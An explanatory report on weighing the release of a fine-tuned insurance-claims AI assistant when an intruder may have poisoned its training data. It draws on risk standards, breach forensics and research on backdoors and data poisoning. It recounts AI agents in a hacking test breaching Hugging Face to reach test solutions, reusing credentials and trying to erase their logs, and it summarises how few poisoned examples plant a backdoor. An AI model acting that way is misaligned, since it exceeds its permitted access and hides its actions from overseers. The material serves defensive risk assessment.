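# Recommending whether to deploy an AI system when a security breach is not fully understood

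## The decision and what is not known

Organisations that build or adapt AI systems sometimes discover, shortly before a release, that an intruder has been inside their network. If the intruder could have changed a system's training data, the system may now behave in ways its developers never intended, and they may be unable to find out for certain. They still have to decide whether to release it. A risk assessment for that decision covers what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do, and ends with a recommendation to the person with the authority to act on it.

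The following example is invented. An insurer wants to release an AI assistant that works on its customers' claims. Its engineers built the assistant by fine-tuning an existing language model, which means training it further, on the insurer's own examples. The security team then discovered that an intruder had been able to add, change or delete those examples for up to 40 days. Logs from 26 of the 40 days show no tampering, and no logs survive from the other 14. The insurer has an offline copy of the examples from before the intrusion. Nobody has identified the intruder.

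Training data are the examples a model learns from, and the insurer supplied the part used for fine-tuning. Data poisoning means altering training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. It can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, the assistant might recommend payment for every claim containing a certain phrase but handle all other claims properly, so staff who never type the phrase would notice nothing odd.

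Intrusion scope covers which systems, data and permissions an intruder reached, and when. The insurer has established that the intruder had write access to the fine-tuning data, but not whether the intruder reached anything else. The access lasted at most 40 days and may have been shorter.

The risk terms come from general standards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) defines risk assessment as the process of identifying, estimating and prioritising risks to information security. It defines impact as the magnitude of harm to expect when someone discloses, changes or destroys information without authority, or when information is lost. The International Organization for Standardization's *Risk management* (2018), better known as ISO 31000, defines likelihood as the chance of something happening. It lets an assessor express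 that chance in words or numbers and estimate it by measurement or judgement. The insurer needs that flexibility because nobody has records of enough similar intrusions to calculate how often they end in poisoned data.

NIST treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact. ISO defines it more broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes good outcomes as well as bad ones. The difference matters somewhat here because the insurer also loses something by not deploying the assistant.

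### Chance variation and missing knowledge

The intruder either altered the examples or did not, and the insurer does not know which, so this uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. If the assistant does have a backdoor, how much it costs in the first month depends partly on which claims happen to arrive and which of them staff happen to check. That is chance variation, and it would remain even if the insurer knew everything about the intrusion.

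A coin hidden under a cup and a coin that nobody has tossed yet both get even odds of heads. Lifting the cup shows how the hidden coin landed, but no inspection can show how the untossed coin will land. Inspection can at most show whether the untossed coin is fair, which is missing knowledge of the same kind as how the hidden coin landed.

Further investigation can therefore reduce only missing knowledge. To reduce its exposure to chance variation, the insurer has to change how it uses the assistant, for instance by giving it fewer claims or having people check more of its work. A leader who responds to every uncertainty by asking for another week of forensics is treating chance variation as if it were missing knowledge.

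More investigation does not always fill the gaps in what is known. If nobody kept the logs for the 14 days, more searching will not recover them, and an intruder could have altered a file in a single unlogged day. Engineers can also compare the current data with the offline copy, but this will show every legitimate change since the copy was made, so somebody has to distinguish those changes from any made by an intruder.

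NIST lists four reasons why uncertainty is inherent in evaluating risk: the future may not resemble the past, knowledge of the threat is incomplete, technologies have undiscovered vulnerabilities, and systems have unrecognised dependencies. Most of this is missing knowledge that somebody could in principle look for. But NIST also observes that late in a system's development, the cost of evaluating its security controls may outweigh the benefit of a better-informed decision. The same reasoning applies to forensic work on the insurer's data. Each extra week of work delays the release, which is justified only if some possible finding would change what the insurer does.

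### The standard sequence and the facts it needs

Under ISO 31000, the organisation first sets the scope of the assessment and the criteria for judging risks. It then identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats the risks, and it reviews, keeps records and communicates throughout. NIST has four steps: frame, assess, respond and monitor. "Assess" corresponds roughly to identification and analysis in ISO 31000, and "respond" to treatment. The "respond" step also includes comparing risks with the organisation's risk tolerance, which ISO treats as a separate evaluation stage. An assessor can work with either, but this report uses ISO's names from here on.

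Identification is the easiest step for the insurer. NIST recommends threat scenarios, in which a threat source causes a sequence of events that ends in harm. The insurer can quickly write one in which the intruder edits some examples, the engineers train the assistant on them, the assistant acquires a backdoor, and an accomplice submits a claim containing the trigger. It can just as easily write one in which the intruder came to steal customer records and never touched an example. Both fit the 26 days of clean logs. Identification only requires a list of what may have happened, so the insurer does not yet have to determine which scenario is true.

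The difficulty begins with analysis, when the assessor must assign a likelihood and an impact to each scenario. In NIST's three steps for likelihood, the assessor estimates how likely a threat event is to begin, estimates how likely it is to cause harm once begun, and combines the two. For a hostile actor, the first estimate typically rests on the actor's intent, capability and choice of target, and it covers a stated period such as the next six months.

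For the insurer, the event whose beginning is in doubt lies in the past. The break-in happened. Tampering either followed or did not, and only the harm from it lies ahead. In symbols, the chance that tampering during this intrusion leads to harm within a given period is

P(harm) = P(tampering) × P(harm, given tampering).

P(tampering) is the insurer's degree of belief that tampering occurred, and it should change as evidence comes in. P(harm, given tampering) is a forecast that depends on what the insurer lets the assistant do. NIST's three inputs, capability, intent and choice of target, help only partly in estimating the probability of tampering. Write access largely establishes capability, but the insurer has almost no evidence about intent or choice of target because it does not know who the intruder was. It will therefore have to express the probability of tampering as a range, and it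 will need to estimate the possible losses separately.

Evaluation means comparing the result with criteria that the organisation set beforehand. Some industries have exact criteria. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review led from the University of Oxford, gives two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

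Criteria of this kind work when the estimate is narrow enough to fall entirely above or below the limit. If the insurer's range for tampering runs from well below its limit to well above it, the insurer can't tell whether the limit has been exceeded. The insurer may also have no limit to compare with, if it never considered this kind of event when it wrote its criteria. If it sets one now, with a release date approaching, people may suspect that somebody chose the limit to get the answer they wanted.

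Treatment is the choice of what to do about the risk. NIST lists acceptance, avoidance, mitigation, sharing and transfer. An assessor would normally match the treatment to the size of the risk, but the insurer has not yet been able to establish that size. Some treatments depend less than others on the missing fact. Retraining the assistant from the offline copy would remove the effect of any tampering with the examples during the 40 days, but only if the insurer has dated the start of the intrusion correctly and the intruder reached nothing else that goes into training. ISO defines a control as any measure that maintains or modifies a risk, and cautions that controls may not always have the effect that people intend or assume.

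The sequence is still useful. The 2018 edition of ISO 31000 emphasizes iteration more than the previous edition did, so that new knowledge can lead to revisions at each stage. NIST says that any assessment is valid only for a limited time, and suggests giving ranges instead of single values when the uncertainty is large. The insurer can go through all four stages with ranges, act on the result, and repeat them when the forensic team reports.

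### Who recommends and who decides

The person who carries out the assessment should not also accept the risk. *Risk Owner*, an entry in the drilling industry's IADC Lexicon, reproduces ISO's 2009 definition of a risk owner as the "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage a risk". NIST divides the work in much the same way. Assessments inform decision makers, and an authorising official decides whether to operate a system as it stands or to add security controls.

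At the insurer, the assessor might be the head of security, and the risk owner might be the executive who runs claims, or someone more senior if the possible loss exceeds what that executive is authorized to accept. The assessor is responsible for the evidence and reasoning, while the risk owner makes the decision and is accountable for it. The risk owner may also consider matters outside the assessor's field, such as a backlog of claims or a promise to a regulator.

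Keeping the estimate separate from the recommendation protects the estimate from the assessor's preferences. An assessor who privately favours delay can round the probability of tampering up until delay looks unavoidable, and one under pressure to meet a launch date can round it down. Either way, the risk owner receives a figure that mixes evidence with preference, and has no way to tell them apart. NIST warns that quantitative assessments lose much of their rigour when they contain hidden subjective judgements. An assessor who thinks the insurer should wait can say so in the recommendation, where the risk owner is free to disagree, without changing the probability.

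The risk owner can also defensibly reject the recommendation. Releasing the assistant despite advice to wait would not show that the assessment had failed if the owner understood what the assessor did not know and openly accepted that uncertainty.

### What remains unsolved

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists unresolved problems at each stage of risk management for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems that can perform a wide range of tasks. It offers no solutions, and its 29 authors may not agree with every point. One open question about deployment is which decision-making methods can support trade-offs between competing objectives when uncertainty is high and many impacts are hard to quantify. The paper classes this as a problem of fit between frontier AI and traditional risk management. On this view, developers could apply existing methods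 more diligently and still lack an answer. The April 2026 version keeps the question in the same words.

The candidate methods are familiar. Cost–benefit analysis compares expected gains and losses. Decision trees lay out choices and their outcomes in order. Multi-criteria analysis weights several objectives at once. Robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risk, tests each option against many possible futures. Ziosi and colleagues consider all four methods' suitability for frontier AI largely untested. They also call cost–benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical settings with high uncertainty, because it handles unquantifiable harms poorly.

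That objection is weaker against the insurer than against the developer of a system that might help someone build a weapon. The loss from a wrongly paid claim can be measured in money, and the harm from a wrongly refused one can still be estimated, though it is harder to value, particularly for the customer. Cost–benefit reasoning therefore seems usable for the claims assistant, so long as the assessor shows how much the result changes when the uncertain figures change.

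Two more of the open problems Ziosi and colleagues describe apply to the insurer. The first concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to deploy in a particular setting. Several AI developers have begun to use them. Ziosi and colleagues question whether they suit a technology whose risks are numerous and hard to model, since a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. If the insurer wrote a safety case today, it would have to argue that the assistant is safe despite having no logs for 14 days. The second problem is how to combine risks. Ziosi and colleagues write that it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable. If the assistant performs well in every other respect, somebody has to decide whether a possible backdoor should rule out deployment by itself or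 be weighed alongside everything else.

The review excludes security concerns from its discussion of measures for reducing risk. Its account of the difficulty of deployment decisions therefore applies to systems whose developers know what went into them, and an unexplained intrusion adds another difficulty.

### Whether a published standard covers the case

ISO 31000 applies to any kind of risk in any organisation. Its clauses cover principles, framework and process, and none is specifically about security breaches or AI. According to ISO, organisations cannot use it for certification, so the insurer could follow it fully and still have no certificate to show a regulator.

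NIST's guide comes closer. It deals with information security and names unauthorised modification of information as one of the harms. It also describes targeted risk assessments, which each answer one question. One of its examples, how to revise an earlier assessment in light of incidents that have occurred, is very nearly the insurer's question, but the passage doesn't explain how to answer it. NIST also sets no specific requirements for the method, level of detail or format of any assessment. The guide dates from September 2012, long before insurers were fine-tuning language models, and as of March 2026 NIST listed no later revision.

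ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, both from 2023, are standards specifically for AI. Ziosi and colleagues say that they mainly address narrow AI systems. They might therefore suit a claims assistant better than a frontier model, but that does not settle whether either one covers a suspected intrusion into training data.

Neither ISO 31000 nor NIST's guide provides a ready-made rule for releasing a model while such an intrusion remains unexplained, and the Oxford-led review does not set out to provide one. Three documents are too few to show that no such rule exists, and there may well be one in an AI standard or in a regulator's guidance for insurers. Without one, the insurer can use the stages and the vocabulary, but it has to decide for itself how much it will accept not knowing when it releases the model.

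## Finding out what the intruder could have reached

Before the insurer can decide how much uncertainty to accept, its security team has to work out what is unknown. The team can start by estimating the most the intruder could have reached and the longest period in which that was possible. It can often establish these limits even when it can't determine what happened within them.

### Permissions, dates and logs

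Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let a person or program into a system. The team lists every credential the intruder took or could have taken, and notes what each one allowed its holder to read and to write. An intruder who could only read the insurer's training examples may have stolen customers' details, but cannot have poisoned the assistant.

Some credentials lead to others. If the intruder could open a file containing a second key, that key and everything it opens go on the list too, and this repeats until there is nothing new to add. It is easy to miss some entries. Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets, was breached in July 2026. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), an IT company's summary of the platform's own findings, reports that a simple scan of the logs recovered only 25 per cent of the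 stolen secrets. The intruder had encoded its traffic, and investigators recovered the rest once they could decode it.

The team then sets two dates for each credential. The first is the earliest day the intruder could have used it, which may be well before the first use anyone can see. The second is the day the credential stopped working. If the insurer's engineers issued the stolen key 40 days before the security team revoked it, nobody can have used it for more than 40 days, whatever the logs show. This limit applies only to that key, and a second key with the same permissions would need its own dates.

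Investigators who date an intrusion from its first visible trace may date it too late. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) examines how a hacking group linked to China read email that Microsoft hosted. Microsoft had given 15 May 2023 as the start. The Board, a US government panel set up to review major cyber incidents, heard that the group may have got in earlier, because Microsoft had based its date on logs that are normally kept for 30 days.

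Finally, for each credential and each day between the two dates, the team checks whether a log exists and whether it would record the event in question. Login records would show that somebody entered the insurer's storage, but not whether they changed an example. The 26 days of logs therefore count as coverage only if they record changes to the examples. The other 14 days, 35 per cent of the period, have no coverage.

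### Why "could have written" comes first

The insurer can establish from the system's configuration that the intruder was able to write to the examples during those 14 days, but it has no log showing whether the intruder did. The missing log isn't evidence that the examples are unchanged, so the insurer should start by treating every example as possibly changed.

Wrongly dropping a file from scope is also worse than wrongly keeping one. Checking an untouched file only wastes time, but an altered file that the team drops goes into the model without anyone looking at it again. The assessor has to estimate the likelihood of tampering separately, because a file can belong in scope even when tampering is unlikely.

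Used alone, this assumption can produce limits too wide to act on. The group that attacked Microsoft had stolen a signing key, which let it forge proof that it was a legitimate user. Because of a flaw in Microsoft's systems, the key opened essentially any account on Exchange Online, the company's email service. Microsoft searched for traces of the forged credentials and eventually identified 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts that the group had entered. An investigation limited to the US State Department, the first victim to notice, would have missed the other 21 organisations.

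Evidence other than logs can also narrow the limits. According to noze, Hugging Face confirmed that the intruder had obtained write access to its source code. It then compared its published software with stored digests (short fingerprints computed from a file's contents), and they matched. Digests stored before an intrusion are one form of provenance record, or evidence of where data came from and what has changed since. The comparison works even for days with no logs.

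A comparison shows only a file's state at the time of the check, so it would miss changes by an intruder who altered the insurer's training examples and restored them after the training run. The insurer would do better to check the exact files that the training run read, if its engineers kept a copy. Without stored digests, it can compare those files only with the offline copy.

### Gaps in the logs

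The most common cause of a gap in the records is a retention limit. Storage costs money, so systems delete records after a set number of days. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes intruders who stayed inside networks for nearly 400 days, while a common retention period is 90 days. By the time anyone noticed the intruders, the records of how they got in had been deleted.

Some records never exist because nobody switched on the logging. The State Department noticed the intrusion into its email through a log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. The Board recommended that cloud providers include a minimum standard of logging in their routine service at no extra charge.

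Privacy settings can have the same effect. The insurer's examples contain medical and financial details, and a log that copied every edit would create a second store of them for someone to steal. A cautious designer might therefore record that an account saved a file but not what changed. That is a sensible default, but after an intrusion the team can see only that a file changed, not how.

Intruders also delete records. OpenAI's own AI models carried out the Hugging Face intrusion. In its technical report on the intrusion, OpenAI found that the models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs, but that none of the attempts it observed had altered the logs its graders and monitors read. This is only partly reassuring, because investigators are least likely to observe the deletions that succeed.

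The meaning of a gap in the logs depends on whether the records expired or someone deleted them. Expiry removes every record past a certain age, so the gap is no evidence about the intruder. If the intruder deleted the records, they could write to the logging system, and their choice of what to delete suggests that the missing records contained something worth hiding. The surviving logs also become less reliable, since the intruder may have edited them. If the insurer found that the intruder had deleted the logs for its 14 missing days, it could no longer rely on the 26 clean days unless a separate system, out of the intruder's reach, held a matching copy.

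The position of the gap helps the team tell expiry from deletion. Suppose the insurer's system keeps logs for 30 days, and the team copied them to safe storage four days after revoking the key. The copy would start at day 15 of the 40-day intrusion, so expiry would fully explain the missing first 14 days. (Copying the logs on the day of revocation would have saved four more days.) If the missing days fell in the middle of the intrusion, or if other systems with the same settings still had records for those dates, expiry would not explain the gap and the team should suspect deletion.

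### How long intruders go unnoticed

Published figures on dwell time, the time between an intruder's arrival and discovery, offer a rough check on the insurer's 40 days. Kutscher's summary draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, carried out in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. Mandiant (2026) attributes the overall rise largely to these two groups.

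The insurer's limit is nearly three times the overall median and about a third of the median for espionage. The insurer does not know who the intruder was, so it cannot use either figure to date the intrusion. But the espionage median is a reason to check the start date again. Forty days would be a short stay for a spy by this measure, and the team may have found only the most recent of several keys. The medians also cover only intrusions that somebody discovered and Mandiant investigated, so they leave out any that are still going on unnoticed.

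Kutscher's summary attributes 32 per cent of intrusions to software vulnerabilities, 11 per cent to voice phishing, 10 per cent to an earlier compromise and 6 per cent to email phishing. It does not report how often investigators fail to find the entry route. The remaining 41 per cent may include other known routes as well as unexplained cases, so it may overstate how often the route stayed unknown.

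### Sorting the facts

Once the team has its credentials, dates and logs, it can put every statement about the intrusion into one of four groups.

| Group | What puts a statement there | Example from the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Direct evidence supports it | The intruder had write access to the fine-tuning examples |
| Ruled out | A check that would have found it came back empty | The intruder used the stolen key after the team revoked it |
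| Not yet examined | Evidence may exist, but nobody has finished looking | The intruder reached other systems that feed the training run |
| Impossible to establish | No surviving evidence could settle it | The intruder altered some examples and restored them during the 14 unlogged days |

The last two groups call for different decisions. A leader can reasonably delay a release so that someone can examine a statement nobody has checked. If no evidence can settle a statement, the risk owner has to accept the uncertainty or choose an option that doesn't depend on the statement, such as retraining from the offline copy.

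Assessors under pressure are most likely to go wrong by listing a possibility as "ruled out" merely because nobody has found evidence of it. They can rule out tampering on the 26 logged days only if the logs record every change and the intruder could not edit them. "No evidence of tampering" can describe a thorough search or no search at all, so the team should write down what it checked, over which dates, and whether the check could have found tampering.

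Each entry also needs its own date, because entries change status. An entry as broad as "the network" or "customer data" is hard to update correctly when one system turns out to be clean and another does not.

### Microsoft's stolen key

An organisation can investigate a breach at length and still be unable to answer some questions about it. In June 2023 Microsoft realised that somebody was using one of its signing keys, and it drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft. They ranged from an insider taking the key when Microsoft created it to an adversary breaking encryption with a quantum computer. For each hypothesis, teams tried to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen the same way, and that Microsoft would now detect it. Nine months after the discovery the work was still going on, and the Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when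 the intruders had obtained the key.

Microsoft was still able to cut off the access by invalidating the key. Almost immediately, it saw the group turn to phishing to get back into the same mailboxes, which it took as a sign that the key no longer worked. An organisation can close a route without knowing how the intruder found it, but it is harder to tell what else the intruder took along the way. The Board recorded that the possible theft of other keys and sensitive data remained unresolved. Similarly, the insurer can end the access its stolen key gave by revoking it, but the team can't be sure that the list of credentials is complete until it knows how the intruder got the key.

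Microsoft then gave the public an explanation that its evidence did not support. On 6 September 2023 it wrote that the group had most probably taken the key from a crash dump, a copy of memory that a computer saves when it fails. The group would have reached the dump during an earlier intrusion in 2021. Microsoft had only theorised that this was technically feasible. In November it told the Board that it had realised soon after publishing that the post was inaccurate, because it had found no crash dump containing the key. It corrected the post on 12 March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so.

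Microsoft still believed that the 2021 intrusion was probably connected, because it was the only other time it knew of this group entering its network, but it had no specific evidence of a connection. The inference is weak because it assumes that Microsoft had detected all of the group's earlier intrusions. In the four-way sorting, the theft route belonged under "not yet examined" while the teams worked, but the September post presented it as nearly confirmed. Anyone who relied on the post in those six months had a more definite account of the theft than Microsoft's own investigators did.

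### What Hugging Face and OpenAI said, and when

The public statements made over six weeks about the scope of the intrusion at Hugging Face show how far such statements turn out to be accurate.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, within part of the company's production infrastructure. It gave only approximate dates, saying that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion "earlier this week" and that the intruder had moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the platform), and had verified that its published packages and container images were clean. It was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected partner or customer data,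 and it did not know which AI model was behind the attack.

That disclosure put most of its statements in the right groups. It separated confirmed access from a completed check of the software, and it described the work on customer data as unfinished.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test of their hacking ability. Its statement covered its own research environment and Hugging Face's production infrastructure, where the models had gone to get the test's solutions. OpenAI described the findings as preliminary and gave no dates for the intrusion. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no timeline for it.

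A list of credentials helped connect the two companies' investigations. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts, from a talk by OpenAI, that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI's technical report dates that exchange to 20 July. Hugging Face had also found one of OpenAI's internal hostnames in its investigation.

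*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the summary of a detailed post-mortem that Hugging Face published on 27 July. According to the post-mortem, the intrusion lasted from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions "that we were able to recover", so the number is a minimum. The review of customer data had now found that the intruder accessed five datasets, apparently connected with the test, and read operational records of search queries. Hugging Face found no effect on any other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages.

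This reconstruction rested on unusually good evidence. Hugging Face had retrieved some of the AI agents' own logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base, and it matched those logs with its own records. An insurer that has not identified its intruder has only its own records, so it should not expect the same precision.

The next day, 28 July, OpenAI disclosed in an update that its models had also entered four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other evaluations. The models had used one of the four accounts as a relay for the attack and another for storage, and had only read from the other two. OpenAI had found nothing else as severe as the intrusion at Hugging Face.

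The known scope of the breach narrowed in one respect on 29 July. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) noted that Hugging Face had quietly changed its post-mortem to make clear that the intruder had not compromised Modal, a cloud computing company. The agents had entered an application that one of Modal's customers had left unsecured. The correction meant that Modal's other customers had no reason to check their own systems.

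OpenAI published its technical report and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. According to the technical report, agents compromised Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its production workers, the machines that process datasets. They also obtained production credentials and limited internal data, downloaded four private code repositories, and gained administrator-level access to one connected cluster.

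The report also described earlier activity in May, when agents in other OpenAI training runs used exposed Hugging Face user tokens without permission, once to look for a file and later to create a repository. OpenAI had no evidence that the later activity was connected with the July incident. The start date therefore depends on which event is being dated. Agents first used somebody else's Hugging Face token on 13 May, Hugging Face's reconstruction begins on 9 July, and the compromise of its production systems began on 11 July. The insurer needs the date when somebody could first write to its examples, which may differ from the date when the intruder first entered the network.

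The end date also moved, because on 19 July agents from a different model regained administrator access to an internal OpenAI service using key material that the earlier activity had left behind. Unauthorized access can continue after the original intruder is gone if a copied key still works. OpenAI also confirmed that agents had replaced a trusted software image in its systems with one they controlled, and it found no evidence that any other workload had used the replacement. OpenAI might have missed this change if it had looked only for damage.

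METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations, published a separate report on the same day. OpenAI describes it as an investigation of the models' alignment, meaning whether they acted as their developers intended, so it is not a second forensic check of which systems the agents reached. Breached.Company (2026), a security news site, corrects its own early story that a single agent had worked over one weekend. It counts four independent accounts of the incident, including one from the maker of a product involved, and finds that they corroborate each other on the forensics. The accounts are not fully independent, however, because OpenAI had contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem. OpenAI also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI.

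None of this contradicted Hugging Face's central claim of 16 July, that its published software was clean. The later accounts of its private source code are harder to reconcile. According to noze, Hugging Face's post-mortem confirmed that the intruder had write access and had opened a pull request, a proposal to change the code, but its review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes. OpenAI's report states that agents modified a private source repository and opened a draft pull request, and that the branch was later deleted without any change reaching a release. Both accounts may be accurate if Hugging Face reviewed only what remained after the deletion. They lead to the same conclusion about whether the released software was safe, but someone who searched only the surviving branches would wrongly conclude that the intruder had never written to the source code. The insurer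 could make the same mistake if it compared only the latest version of its examples with the offline copy.

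## What altered training data can do to a model

If the intruder altered some of the insurer's examples, the harm depends on what the altered examples were meant to teach the model, how many there were, and which stage of training used them. The insurer may never learn the intruder's aim, but it can determine the training stage from its own records.

### Degradation, bias and backdoors

Crude tampering makes a model worse overall. If an intruder scrambled the recommended payments in a large part of the insurer's examples, the assistant would misjudge ordinary claims, and staff would probably notice. This would waste the insurer's time without helping a fraudster much.

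A more selective intruder could bias the assistant on one subject, for instance by teaching it to trust every invoice from a certain repair garage. This may not take many examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which 100 altered fine-tuning examples made a model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. The bias shows whenever the subject comes up, so a tester who looks at that garage's claims has a fair chance of finding it.

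A backdoor gives a tester much less evidence. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, warns that backdoors stay dormant during normal testing. Specialised tests can look for them in a finished model, but these tests also have limits.

In joint guidance on AI data security with US, British and New Zealand agencies, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) advises operators to suspect an attack when a system's inputs or performance change abruptly, and ordinary ageing of the data when they change slowly. This is sensible advice for degradation, but it doesn't help with a backdoor, which may not change performance on everyday claims at all.

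### Which stage of training was exposed

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it taken from the public web. Fine-tuning uses a far smaller set of examples that show how the model should respond. Many developers then train the model on pairs of answers to the same question, with the preferred one marked, known as preference data.

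The training stage affects how much altered data an attacker needs. Later training can weaken the effect of altered data, and less training follows fine-tuning than pretraining. The stage also affects what the alteration is likely to do. At the insurer, each fine-tuning example shows a claim and the recommendation the assistant should make, so an intruder who edits one changes what the assistant is taught to recommend. An intruder who edits preference data changes which of several possible answers the model favours.

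The insurer started from an existing model, so an intruder in its network had no access to the pretraining data. The known exposure is in the fine-tuning data. If the insurer also trained the assistant on claims handlers' choices between draft answers, the security team needs to find out whether the stolen key also gave write access to those files.

### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to describe the amount of altered data as a share of the training set. Larger models train on more data, so this implied that an attacker would need more altered documents to affect a larger model. Souly and colleagues, mainly at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens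 (words or parts of words). Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 altered documents.

The altered documents were meant to create a harmless backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then calculated the perplexity of the output, which measures how improbable the text is. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 altered documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size by the end of training. With 100, no model learned the backdoor.

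Anthropic estimates that the 250 documents contained roughly 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The share fell more than twentyfold while the effect stayed about the same, so the effect depended on the number of altered documents rather than their share of the data. This may be because larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution.

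The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to the insurer's situation. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on examples that taught it to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. For a given number of altered examples, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how often the backdoor worked. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service gave a similar result. The altered Llama model behaved normally without the trigger and did about as well on standard tests as one trained on clean data.

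Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic later training, and that they tried only a few simple behaviours. In a separate experiment, they used a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened it. Anthropic adds that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models, and that earlier work found more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code, harder to plant.

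Anthropic also argues that the result is of limited use to attackers, whose main difficulty is getting any altered data into a training set. This is reasonable for the public web, but the insurer can't rely on it, because the intruder could write to its training examples for up to 40 days.

### Later results on pretraining

*TARE* (2026) reproduces the 250-document result in a different setup, with three training runs for each number of documents. The backdoor worked almost every time with 250 documents, and adding more did not make it stronger. With 50 documents it still worked in 56 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the run and the measure. The test covered a single small model of 410 million parameters, but it shows that a backdoor can work with fewer than 250 documents.

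More harmful behaviour appears to need many more documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in pretraining that would make an AI agent issue a malicious computer command, then gave the models their full later training on clean data. About 500,000 documents were altered, or 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, one kind of trigger produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test prompts, and another kind did so on 10.5 per cent. The backdoor was stronger in larger models. It did not show up in general ability tests, where altered and clean models scored within a point of each other.

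When Hu and colleagues cut the number of documents to 2,500, the weaker trigger produced the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts in a single run. That is a much weaker effect than in the gibberish experiment, with ten times its 250 documents. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell how much of this is due to the behaviour and how much to the later training. But the result is reason enough not to treat 250 as the number of documents that will corrupt any model in any way.

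### Fine-tuning and preference data together

Attackers need to alter fewer examples in fine-tuning. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites earlier studies in which as few as 10 hostile examples undid a model's training to refuse harmful requests. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 24,500 fine-tuning examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse. Altering 90 of those refusals (2 per cent) created a backdoor that worked on more than 90 per cent of prompts containing the trigger.

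Clean preference training then brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero in every model the researchers tried. But when they altered the preference data too, changing 1 per cent or less of the relevant records at each stage was enough to make the backdoor work nearly every time. They concluded that clean preference training had only deactivated the backdoor, which an assessor could easily mistake for removing it. Checking the stages one at a time would therefore have understated the danger.

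Even the deactivation isn't dependable. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), clean preference training reduced a planted behaviour in a 3-billion-parameter model, but the behaviour still worked more than half the time and the model became less useful. The insurer should not assume that later clean training has dealt with whatever the intruder did, and if fine-tuning was the last stage, there was no later training.

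Tampering with preference data can be very hard to detect. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) points out that an intruder can switch which of two answers is marked as better without adding a record. The text also stays the same, and because people disagree about which answer is better, a switched mark can pass for an honest difference of opinion. However, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that the effect on a model is less direct and harder to predict than the effect of tampering with numerical rewards.

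Estimates of how much data must be altered vary. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which altering 1 to 5 per cent of preference data meaningfully shifted a model's answers. In the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, altering 2 per cent was enough on its own under one training method, while altering 5 per cent on its own did almost nothing under another. An assessor would need to know which method the developer used before applying either figure.

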